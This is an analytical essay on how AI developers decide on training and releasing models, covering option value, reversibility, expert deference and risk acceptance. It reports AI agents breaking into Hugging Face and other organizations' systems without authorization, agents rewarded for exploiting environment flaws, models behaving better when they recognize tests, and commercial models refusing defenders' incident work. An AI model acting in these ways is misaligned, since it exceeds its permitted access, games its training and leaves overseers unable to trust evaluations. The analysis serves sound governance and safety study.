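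An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. The benefits in the second period depend on something unknown, θ, which the owner learns when that period begins. Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, with 0 for preserved land and 1 for developed land, and E for the average over the possible values of θ. Preserving the land at first is worth

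V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

and developing it at once is worth

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

The maximum is inside the average because the owner who waits learns θ before picking the better use. An owner who ignores the chance to learn would compare the two averages and take the larger, max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}. The average of the maximum minus this larger average is the option value, which economists also call quasi-option value. It is never negative, because choosing the best use in each case can't do worse on average than choosing one use for all cases. It doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

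Publishing an AI model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, is a similar choice. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is harmless, in which case publishing it brings 10 units of long-run benefit, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it does 50 units of harm. Publishing is then worth 4 units on average (9 minus 5), so a developer who will learn nothing more should publish. If a few months of tests would show whether the model is dangerous, the developer can wait and publish only if it is harmless, which is worth 9 units on average. The option value of waiting is therefore 5 units (9 minus 4), and publishing at once makes sense only if the benefits of those early months exceed that.

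Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a second notion of option value for business investments. Fisher argued that the two notions are formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. Arrow and Fisher's version is the value of learning if one waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting. If publishing early in the example would have earned 3 units, learning is still worth 5, but the net gain from waiting is 2.

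In the break-even calculation, option value counts in favor of waiting, as do the errors that a review prevents. Suppose competition has raised the loss from delay to 4 units a week, so that a two-week review loses 8 units and saves only 6. If those two weeks also brought evidence worth 5 units, the total benefit would be 11, and waiting would again be worthwhile.

The case for waiting depends on the developer learning something in the meantime. The OECD, in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis, lists the chance to gather new information as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Leaving a model untested on a server for two months provides no such information, but a small trial may. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, treats a pilot as a third option between acting now and waiting. A pilot costs something, but the company learns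 from it and can still decide later whether to commit. Letting a few organizations use a model on the developer's own servers could serve as a pilot for a wider release.

### Which AI decisions can be undone

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), because anyone can download and copy them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

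A hosted release, in which the model stays on the developer's servers, is mostly reversible. The developer can watch how people use it, block some users or withdraw the model. Google replaced one Gemini 4 model with another in its app within weeks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*. But Commey warns that outsiders may steal a hosted model's weights or train an imitation on its answers. Withdrawing the original does not remove those copies or repair damage already done.

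Internal deployment is similar. OpenAI (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, it deactivated and encrypted the internal research model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. By then, the agents had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

The case for waiting is weaker when waiting itself does permanent harm. A defender who lacks a model during an attack can't go back and use it later. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, its staff first tried commercial AI models, which refused to process the attackers' commands. They finished the work with GLM 5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey uses the case to illustrate how restrictions can hold back defenders. In the paper's baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute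 for a withheld model, while defenders need 1.43. These figures are illustrative, and Commey doesn't conclude that developers should publish.

Seven decisions that AI developers face compare roughly as follows.

| Decision | Time to act | Main cost of delay | Can the developer undo it? | Who holds the information | When a mistake shows | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to an instability during training | Minutes to hours | Wasted computing time | Mostly, by returning to a saved copy | Engineers watching the run | Hours to days | Operational |
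| Responding to live misuse | Minutes to hours | More victims | A block, yes; harm already done, no | Monitoring staff | Minutes to days | Operational |
| Withdrawing a model | Hours in an emergency, months for a planned retirement | Continuing harm, or the upkeep of an old model | Yes, if the developer keeps the weights | On-call staff in an emergency; otherwise several teams and the users | Days to weeks | Mixed |
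| Starting a training run | Weeks to months | Idle chips, ground lost to rivals | It can stop the run but not recover the money | Research, safety, security and finance staff | Months | Strategic |
| Internal deployment | Days to weeks | Slower research | Access, yes; what the model has changed, not always | Research, safety and security staff | Days to months, with few outsiders to notice | Mostly strategic |
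| Hosted release | Weeks | Lost sales, users left waiting | Mostly | Many teams and outside testers | Weeks to months | Strategic |
| Open-weight release | Weeks to months | Users and defenders without their own copy | No | Many teams and outside experts | Months to years | Strategic |

These times are typical but can vary, especially for open weights. Commey records that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. The Chinese company Moonshot first offered its Kimi K3 as a hosted model and published the weights eleven days later. Several other developers published their weights on the day of the announcement.

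Circumstances matter most in classifying decisions to withdraw a model. Taking a model offline because it is deleting files is operational, but retiring an old one that people have grown attached to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is strategic.

### Checkpoints and short release cycles

A training run that lasts for months begins with a strategic decision and then requires many operational ones. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. If training becomes unstable, they can return to the last good checkpoint and resume with different settings, with little need to involve executives. Executives can also use a checkpoint to reconsider whether to continue the run.

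The engineers get quick feedback on some questions. The main signal during pretraining is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) notes that developers can run almost no direct experiments at the largest scale, but that a model's performance is remarkably predictable from its size and the amount of data. If a run departs from the forecast, the engineers know early that something is wrong.

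A training run that follows the forecast may still produce a model with unwanted abilities or habits. According to figures from Kaplan reported in The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference in capability arose after pretraining. Axios reported that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found evidence that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. The people watching a run are therefore well placed to judge whether it is working, but much less qualified to decide whether the company should want the resulting model.

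Release cycles have also become short enough to blur the distinction between strategic and operational decisions. Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. In July, Google had announced a move to almost monthly releases, which Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* interpreted as a response to the pace of Google's rivals. A company that releases a model every two weeks can't spend a month on each decision unless the reviews overlap.

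Safety preparation and model development can overlap to some extent. Gemini 4 was still in pretraining in July, four months before Neon appeared, so safety staff could have begun preparing their tests well before the model was finished. Successive models may also differ very little. Neon scored one point more than its predecessor, Carbon, on Artificial Analysis's index and cost about 17% less per task. Reviewers who examined one model thoroughly can concentrate on what has changed in the next.

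Splitting a release into small updates can let the same total risk go unreviewed, as the break-even calculation shows. If a release with 100 units at stake is split into five updates with 20 at stake in each, reviewing one update saves 1.2 units. If a two-week delay still loses 2 units, no single update justifies a review, although together the five carry the same risk as the one large release, which did justify one. Delaying a minor update should lose less, and if it lost a fifth as much, each review would still be worthwhile. Under strong competition, the loss may not shrink that much. The developer could then review several updates together, and decide in advance how far a model may depart from the last one reviewed before it needs another review.

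## Whether applying the principle to slow decisions is a category error

A company that has time for a review must still settle whose judgement will prevail. Deference to expertise would give the decision to whoever knows most about the model. A critic could object that the principle suits real-time operations, such as those on a flight deck, and that applying it to a decision planned over weeks is a category error. The strength of this objection depends partly on what people have proposed, and most who recommend HRO principles to AI developers ask for something milder than giving the decision to the person who knows most.

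### How literally AI researchers take the principle

Some papers apply deference to expertise only to crises, as *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* does in its brief discussion of high-reliability organizations (HROs). *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025), which applies the five HRO principles to AI agents, describes deference as "respecting knowledge over hierarchy during critical situations". The critic does not object to this version, because it does not cover planned decisions.

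Dietterich sets no such limit, and lets members of an HRO decide matters within their expertise at any time. But these members operate an AI system that is already in use. For the slow decision of whether to deploy a system at all, Dietterich's separate rule is to keep AI out of situations where the surrounding organization can't achieve high reliability. The example is face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, with 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich thinks a police force could cope with that by having staff check every alarm, among other precautions, but that a lone officer with a face-recognizing body camera could not when confronting someone who may be armed. Although that officer is the person at the scene, someone else has to decide well in advance whether to issue the camera.

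Several papers from 2026 discuss decisions to train and release models, but they mostly give the expert a right to object or to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues take from HRO research its attention to weak signals, protection of dissent and readiness to interrupt work. They compare this to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw lessons for AI from industrial disasters. They write that a good safety culture allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety requires it, but also that HROs clearly assign accountability for decisions, even when they spread responsibility for safety widely. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, go further. They want safety organizations to have the authority to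 delay or halt a deployment without being overridden by managers under pressure to ship.

Other papers borrow from the theory more loosely. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests that researchers might someday turn theories like those about HROs into quantitative principles for delegating tasks to AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors judge whether a developer has a culture of actively looking for hidden faults, on a scale that ranks "high-reliability" cultures highest. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a design for getting dependable work out of language models, uses "deference to expertise" to mean taking the consensus of several "expert" opinions, all produced by models.

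The critic objects to the general wording of the principle. Weick and Sutcliffe don't restrict it to emergencies, so a reader could easily apply it to the release of a model. But the literal version, in which the best-informed employee decides whether to release a model, is hard to find in this literature.

### Two meanings of "category error"

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the idea famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he called it a "category mistake". Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who tours the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way all of these are organized, but the visitor has taken it for one more building, so the question is confused and no further search of Oxford could answer it. Ryle thought that philosophers made the same mistake when they treated the mind as a second, ghostly thing alongside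 the body.

Deferring to expertise in slow decisions isn't a category error in the strict sense. If executives let their lead evaluator decide whether to release a model, everyone would understand what they had done and could argue about whether it was wise. The charge is stronger against *The Six Sigma Agent*. Deference requires somebody with authority to give way to somebody who knows more, but model outputs have no authority to give up, and a consensus among them doesn't identify an expert. On an aircraft carrier, a vote might even have defeated the purpose of deference, since the sailor who reported a lost tool could have been the only person who knew about it. Deferring on whether a risk is worth taking may also be a category error, if nobody can be an expert on that.

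People usually use "category error" loosely, to mean that someone is applying a rule where the conditions that justify it are absent. For example, airline passengers should obey the cabin crew during an evacuation, but this doesn't give the crew a say in where the airline flies. This looser charge can be partly true, because some of the conditions may hold while others don't.

### The argument against deference in slow decisions

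The critic could argue as follows:

1. Two things justify deference to expertise. There is no time to consult superiors, and people on the spot know things that nobody else knows.
2. Deference also requires people whose expertise is real and whom others can recognize as experts.
3. It requires goals that everyone has already accepted.
4. Decisions to train or release a model lack all of these.
5. So deference to expertise doesn't govern those decisions.

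Research on high-reliability organizations (HROs) gives the critic some support. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes HROs as decentralizing decisions while keeping policy and culture highly centralized. A sailor who stops the flights is acting under a centrally set policy, whereas deciding whether to create or release a model looks more like setting policy.

These premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, however. Something other than lack of time and local knowledge might justify deferring to experts, so the critic must show that the first premise lists every reason for deferring. The fourth premise also treats a release as one judgement, but a release involves many, and experts may be reliable about some and unreliable about others.

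### Whether rank distorts slow decisions too

If a review is worth the delay under the break-even rule, the people with knowledge have time to inform the people with authority, so authority can stay where it is. This makes the first premise plausible at first sight, but in practice senior people can ignore what they hear for years.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example. Barkett and colleagues recount how Boeing, under competitive pressure from Airbus, modified an old aircraft instead of designing a new one, and added software called MCAS to compensate for larger engines. Boeing at first meant the software to push the aircraft's nose down only in the rare situations when it was pointing steeply upward. During development the company gave the software more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and somebody assessed each change as acceptable. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and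 March 2019, after the software responded to faulty sensor data. A congressional investigation found that managers at the US aviation regulator, the FAA, had overruled their own engineers' concerns about the certification process. These managers had plenty of time to listen to the engineers, since they didn't have to decide within seconds.

Barkett and colleagues found a similar pattern in the other two disasters they examined, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In all three cases, people raised concerns through the appropriate channels and the organization overruled them through appropriate processes. The paper attributes much of this to production pressure, which gradually shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution. The first premise is therefore incomplete, because this pressure is a reason for deference that has nothing to do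 with speed. If senior people have stronger reasons to want a particular answer, it may be better to rely on those who don't.

But the 737 MAX also shows how deference to expertise can go wrong. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis and certification work that the FAA nominally oversaw, and after decades of mostly successful cooperation, trust in them had replaced independent checks. They presumably knew the aircraft better than anyone at the agency, so the arrangement would have satisfied a simple rule of deferring to whoever knows most. Barkett and colleagues see the same problem in AI. People learn to evaluate frontier systems by building them, so the expertise accumulates inside the companies that want to release them.

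The FAA's engineers needed a manager who was obliged to answer them, or perhaps the power to hold up the certification. They did not need control of the whole decision. Kroll and colleagues similarly distinguish between being allowed to raise a concern and working in an organization that has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. The sailor on the flight deck has the second kind of standing. A company can grant it for slow decisions too, and has more time to work out which concerns should count.

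Weick and Sutcliffe suggest another reply to the first premise. They write that the front line HROs worry about "is located at all levels", not only at the bottom. In one of their examples, a patient starts to bleed unexpectedly during surgery, and the chief surgeon tells a rattled resident to put a finger on the bleeding instead of looking for an instrument. If senior people have their own front line, so does a release meeting, and the critic can't dismiss the principle by saying that executives are far from the front line.

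This reply makes the principle wider but much less useful. If every level has a front line, people can't work out whom to defer to by asking who is on it. The chief surgeon was close to the problem and also outranked the resident, so the example gives no reason to set rank aside. Executives could likewise say that they deal with investors, regulators and rivals, and that evaluators should defer to them on those matters. They might be right, but a principle that can support either side can't settle a dispute between them. Weick and Sutcliffe also make the remark in a chapter on sensitivity to operations, which is about what people notice, and it doesn't follow that everyone who notices something should decide.

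People on the spot may also have information without understanding it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May, but only an audit in July revealed its wider significance. Deferring to the engineers in May would have achieved little, because they didn't know they had found anything important. This gives the critic some support, since it took a slower and more distant review to understand the problem.

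### When an expert's judgement is reliable

Even where rank distorts a decision, deferring to experts improves it only if they are better judges. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists known for opposing views on expert intuition, asked when people should trust a professional's intuition.

Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would unfold and acted on it if it seemed to work, without comparing it with others. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he knew who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Klein therefore started out as an admirer of experts and Kahneman as a sceptic. They expected to disagree on many points, but to their surprise they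 agreed on most.

Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation calls up a pattern from memory, and the pattern provides the answer. For this to work, the environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

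Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's performance, the price would already reflect it. Experienced firefighters can fail the second when they face something new, such as a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its supports.

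Kahneman and Klein warn against judging an intuition by how confident the person is. People can't tell whether their own intuition comes from skill or from a misleading first impression, and those without skill often feel just as certain. They advise observers to look instead at the person's environment and how the person learned it. They also found that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that a professional is skilled at some parts of a job but not others. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

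A carrier's crew meets Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting expert intuition far better than a release committee does. That is only a limited objection to the committee, because its experts can also present evidence. When a sailor stops the flights, the officers have to trust the sailor's judgement until there is time to ask about it. Evaluators with three weeks of results can show them to colleagues, who can check for mistakes. A slow decision can therefore use experts even if nobody would trust their intuition alone.

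Extra time doesn't make every judgement reliable, though. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study by Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated, experienced experts made long-term forecasts of political and economic events and did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task was impossible, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast. It therefore matters to an AI developer whether a question is more like those the nurses faced or those Tetlock's experts faced.

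### What AI evaluators can know

Running an evaluation is closer to the nurses' work. An evaluator can put a model through the same test a thousand times, plant a known fault to see whether the test finds it, and do the same with the next model. Testers who try to break a model's safeguards know at once when they have succeeded, but they learn less when they fail, because somebody with more patience or different skills might still get through. Executives have good reason to accept the evaluators' answers to questions such as how often the model gave false reports in testing, and little reason to think they could improve on them.

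It is harder to know how the model will behave outside the tests, partly because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with a customer. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* concludes that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception.

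This puts evaluators in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a "wicked" environment, where people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues without washing hands between patients, and so infected them. The hunches kept coming true, and the physician's confidence presumably grew. Similarly, if a test prompts a model to behave well, every new test will confirm the evaluators' good opinion of it, and an evaluator with ten years of such results could be more wrong than a newcomer.

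Rare behaviour is difficult to observe even when the model isn't hiding anything. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the live systems of real organizations. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, a tester who read 1,000 of them at random had only about a 3% chance of seeing even one. Testers relying on their daily experience would have concluded that this didn't happen. Anthropic found the incidents because it knew what to look for and searched all the transcripts. A company can do that before a release, but an engineer can't do it in the middle of an emergency.

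### What AI experts disagree about

Questions about catastrophe resemble those that Tetlock's experts forecast poorly. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, AI alignment lacks base rates, a well-defined list of ways to fail, and stable conditions. Aviation engineers have enough of all three to aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but the paper argues that such a specific number makes no sense for alignment.

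Experts give different estimates of the risk from AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists in AI risk spend months debating with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports that the median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The debate did little to narrow the gap. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Kroll and colleagues, who also write as experts on safety, reject questions about disaster from hypothetical future AI because they think these distract from how real systems cause harm. An executive who wanted to defer would first have to decide which of these people were experts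 on the matter at hand.

Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The specialists' smaller error is a reason to listen to them about what models will be able to do. It is much weaker evidence about who is right on extinction, because someone can foresee a capability and still misjudge its consequences.

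A company's own record of releases is even less informative. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 100 for each release, and another at 1 in 1,000. The first would expect 20 releases to pass without an accident 82% of the time, and the second 98%. After 20 releases without an accident, an executive who had found them equally credible should give the second about a 55% chance of being right. If two officers on a carrier gave the same two estimates for each landing, they would expect 80 and 8 accidents in a deployment with 8,000 landings, and the crew would know within weeks which officer to believe.

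In the AI case, people tend to draw the stronger conclusion anyway, which Barkett and colleagues call "false assurance from prior success". Each generation of models that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, even though the next may be more capable and the earlier record may not apply to it.

Researchers could help outsiders recognize the real experts by checking each other's work, but they seldom do. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. This was a small pilot in which one person coded the papers, and the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations at some length, so researchers in the field seem better at admitting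 uncertainty than at reducing it.

Recognized experts can also overlook a problem that others see. Most pulse oximeters, the devices that measure oxygen in the blood, are far less accurate on darker skin. Kroll and colleagues recount that earlier studies had judged the error acceptable. The US drug regulator didn't issue a formal alert until 2021. Black engineers, who make up 5% of engineers in the United States, did much of the work to expose the problem. A company that had deferred to the established experts would have relied on people who overlooked it.

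The critic's second premise weakens the case for deferring to experts about catastrophe, but it doesn't support the usual alternative, which is to let executives decide because of their rank. Tetlock's experts did about as well as newspaper readers. An executive with no special knowledge and a launch date to meet faces the same difficulties in forecasting and has an additional reason to be optimistic.

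Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with simple statistical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Rules do well where cues are weak because they apply those cues consistently. But people need a body of similar cases to build a rule, and conditions mustn't change so much that it becomes obsolete. A bank can build a lending rule from thousands of past loans, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes to build a rule from.

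*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which nobody can make a well-justified decision to deploy a frontier model, or not to deploy it, without sufficient understanding of the system in its context and of the argument that it is safe enough. On this view, if nobody at a company understands the model well enough, the company shouldn't look for the person who understands it best, because even that person's decision would be unjustified. This usefully corrects the principle, which picks out the best-informed person available without requiring that person to know enough. Taken literally, though, the standard makes withholding the model as unjustified as releasing it. The company has to do one or the other while it learns more, so in practice it will have to treat one of them as the default.

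### Experts who resist challenge

Deference can also change the experts. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, warned in 2014 of a "prima donna syndrome" in organizations that depend on specialists. As the American Association for Physician Leadership summarizes it, people with rare knowledge acquire informal power, and some come to feel that the rules don't apply to them. They resist negative feedback, resent being held accountable like other employees, and believe their expertise outweighs the organization's other concerns. A manager who has learned to defer to such people may find it hard to stop.

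Feedback seems to protect experts from overestimating their expertise. Kahneman and Klein observe that in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, people tend to know the limits of their expertise. Weather forecasters and structural engineers will say when someone else understands the local conditions or the material better. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts get good feedback on their short-term judgements but very little on their long-term ones, and are more prone to overconfidence. AI developers employ people in both positions, and some employees are in both. An evaluator who is right about test results every week can easily become trusted, and self-confident, about forecasts nobody has been able to check.

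Slow decisions at least leave time to challenge the expert, which flight crews often lack, but the challenge has to be genuine. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or the others regarded it as a formality. They think a critic also needs independence, access to information and some influence over the outcome. In a release review, that would mean a second group of specialists who could rerun the first group's tests and would gain nothing by agreeing with the first group.

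The second premise therefore holds for some of the judgements in a release but not others, and deference should vary accordingly. Evaluators have a strong claim to the last word on what their tests found, and a fairly strong one on whether the tests were good enough. They have a much weaker claim on how the model will behave among millions of users, and nobody has a special claim on the chance of a catastrophe. Further tests of GPT-6.1 Astra could have measured its gains and regressions more precisely, but they couldn't have shown how much honesty OpenAI should give up for a model that works harder.

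## Estimating a risk and accepting it

The critic's third premise is that deference to expertise needs goals that everyone already accepts. Carrier crews shared the goal of keeping the deck safe, but people who agree on a model's test results may still disagree about whether to release it.

### Disagreements about ends and about causes

In 1959 the sociologist James Thompson and the anthropologist Arthur Tuden sorted decisions by whether the people making them agree on ends (which outcomes they prefer) and whether they agree on causation (which action will lead to which outcome). Thompson and Tuden matched each of the four combinations with its own way of deciding.

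| | People agree about causes | People disagree about causes |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree about ends** | Computation | Judgement |
| **People disagree about ends** | Compromise | Inspiration |

Computation may be difficult, but it is technical work that an organization can leave to a specialist. When people want the same thing but disagree about how to get it, they need judgement. Thompson and Tuden would then have a group of well-informed people vote, since no single specialist can show the others the answer. People who know what each option will bring but want different things have to bargain. When people agree on neither what they want nor how to get it, they may avoid the issue, or a charismatic leader may unite them behind a new vision, often in a crisis.

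Deference to a single expert fits computation best, but even there Thompson and Tuden required specialists to follow the organization's ranking of outcomes and barred them from deciding matters outside their field. An expert on a carrier's arresting gear can decide how to set it for a landing, but can't decide the ship's priorities. The usual wording of deference to expertise doesn't mention the organization's ranking, perhaps because everyone on a flight deck already knew it.

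A flight-deck emergency mostly calls for computation. The crew all want the aircraft down safely, and they know from thousands of landings what a wrong setting does. An unfamiliar kind of fire would call for judgement, because they would all want it out but might disagree about how to do it. When the officers planned the next day's flights, they had different priorities and reached a compromise, as the scheme would predict.

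Deciding whether to release a model involves all four boxes. Evaluators can compute how often the model gave false reports in testing. Predicting its behaviour among millions of users takes judgement. Weighing honesty against harder work, as OpenAI had to with GPT-6.1 Astra, takes compromise if the staff value the two differently. The staff may also disagree about both how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk is worth running, in which case the decision depends on inspiration. A chief executive might win them over by appealing to the company's mission, but they would know no more about the risk. The company would do better to ask a panel of experts how likely a catastrophe is and decide how much risk to accept some other way.

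The scheme depends on who takes part in the decision. If everyone at the release meeting wants to launch, the decision will look like computation, because the people who would object to the goal aren't in the room.

### Risk assessment and risk management

American regulators had already tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement. By the early 1980s, critics were challenging federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and many other substances, and agencies often struggled to explain the science behind their decisions. Congress asked for a study, which the National Research Council published as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). It distinguished risk assessment, the scientific work of estimating what harm a hazard may do and how likely that harm is, from risk management, the choice of what to do about the hazard given costs, benefits and politics.

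D. Warner North, who served on the committee, recalled its advice in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993). The first recommendation was to keep the concepts of risk assessment and risk management distinct. The committee also wanted agencies to make a written assessment public before deciding, and to have outside scientists review it. A reader could then tell whether an agency had permitted a chemical because it believed the chemical harmless or because it thought the harm worth accepting.

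The committee did not ask agencies to reorganize radically, because it found that the basic problem was incomplete data, which relocating the assessors would not fix. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could keep its evaluators and executives in one company, provided that the evaluators wrote down their estimate before the executives decided. But unlike the agencies, which weren't selling the chemicals they assessed, a developer hopes to sell its model. It therefore has more reason to understate the risk, and the committee's reasoning about organization applies less well to it.

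### Questions that science cannot answer

Some questions seem to belong to risk assessment, but science can't settle them, even though they are questions of fact and can be stated in the language of science. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called them "trans-scientific" in his 1972 paper *Science and Trans-Science*.

Weinberg's first example was whether a very low dose of radiation causes mutations in mice. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies had accepted for the public, would raise the mutation rate by half a per cent if the effect was proportional to the dose. Checking this directly would take about eight billion mice at 95% confidence, and 195 million even at 60%.

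The chance of a catastrophic reactor accident raised a similar difficulty. Engineers listed the ways components could fail and combined the failure rates, arriving at figures such as one accident in ten million years of operation. Weinberg distrusted these figures, partly because nobody could prove that the list was complete. Measuring the rate directly would require running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. Even then, if the estimate was right, the chance of seeing no accident would be more than one in three.

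Weinberg also used the term for questions of value and for questions about how a particular person will behave, such as those President Kennedy faced about Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that these examples mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it can't answer yet. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to wait, because better methods may one day show whether a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, but they won't measure how much honesty is worth.

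Weinberg thought each kind of question needed its own procedure. Scientists should settle scientific questions by debate and mutual criticism. Trans-scientific questions of fact are better suited to an adversarial hearing, like the licensing hearings for American nuclear reactors, where opponents could cross-examine supporters before a board. Questions of value belong to politics when people disagree about the values. Plans for a supersonic airliner raised all three kinds. Weinberg thought the link between sunlight and skin cancer was established science, the effect of the engines' exhaust on the ozone layer was partly trans-scientific, and politicians should decide whether to build the aircraft.

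An expert's authority shrinks as the discussion moves away from what anyone can test. Weinberg wrote that scientists' opinions on questions no one can test carry less weight than their opinions based on rigorous evidence. Those opinions may still be the best available, and engineers have always had to act on incomplete data. Engineers usually allow for what they don't know by overdesigning, for example by making a part thicker than they expect to need. An AI developer can similarly restrict a model more than its test results require.

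### Two deciders with the same estimate

Suppose, though, that the experts have done their work and everyone believes them. A model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm, all of it to people who never agreed to its release. Releasing it would bring $20 million of benefit. The expected loss is

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

One decision-maker subtracts the $10 million loss from the $20 million benefit, gets a net gain of $10 million and releases the model. Another believes that harm to people who never consented should count three times as much. This raises the weighted loss to $30 million, which exceeds the benefit, so the second decision-maker refuses to release it.

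The two deciders agree about the model and the arithmetic, so another month of tests would be pointless unless it changed the estimate a good deal. The second would release the model only if the chance of harm were below 1 in 1,500, and the first would refuse only if it were above 1 in 500. Between those figures they would still disagree, however well they understood the model.

Counting every dollar of harm equally is an ethical position, just as multiplying by three is, though the first decider might call the multiplier arbitrary. Regulators don't always count harm equally. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where they endanger people in schools, hospitals and prisons, and that people who set standards of acceptable risk seldom state the ethical view behind them. Google's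 2018 AI principles, which they cite, allowed the company to go ahead despite a material risk of harm if it believed the "benefits substantially outweigh the risks". In the example, the benefit is twice the expected harm, and the two deciders could disagree about whether that is substantial.

Somebody might still be an expert on how much risk is acceptable. Moral philosophers are better than most people at finding inconsistencies, and could ask the second decider why the multiplier is three rather than two. If there are moral truths, one of the deciders may be mistaken. Deferring to someone on acceptable risk therefore need not be a category error in Ryle's sense. But deference on a carrier's flight deck is reasonable because the crew can see whether an officer sets the arresting gear correctly, and there is no agreed way for executives or anyone else to check whether a philosopher has the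 right multiplier.

### How values enter the estimate

The example keeps facts and values apart by assuming that everyone accepts the estimate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't separate them so fully. No evidence proves a hypothesis beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more confidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

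An AI evaluator faces the same problem. Suppose some odd transcripts may show that a model is deceiving its users on purpose, and the evaluator puts the chance of this at p. Let M be the harm from missing real deception and F the harm from a false alarm. It is better to report deception when

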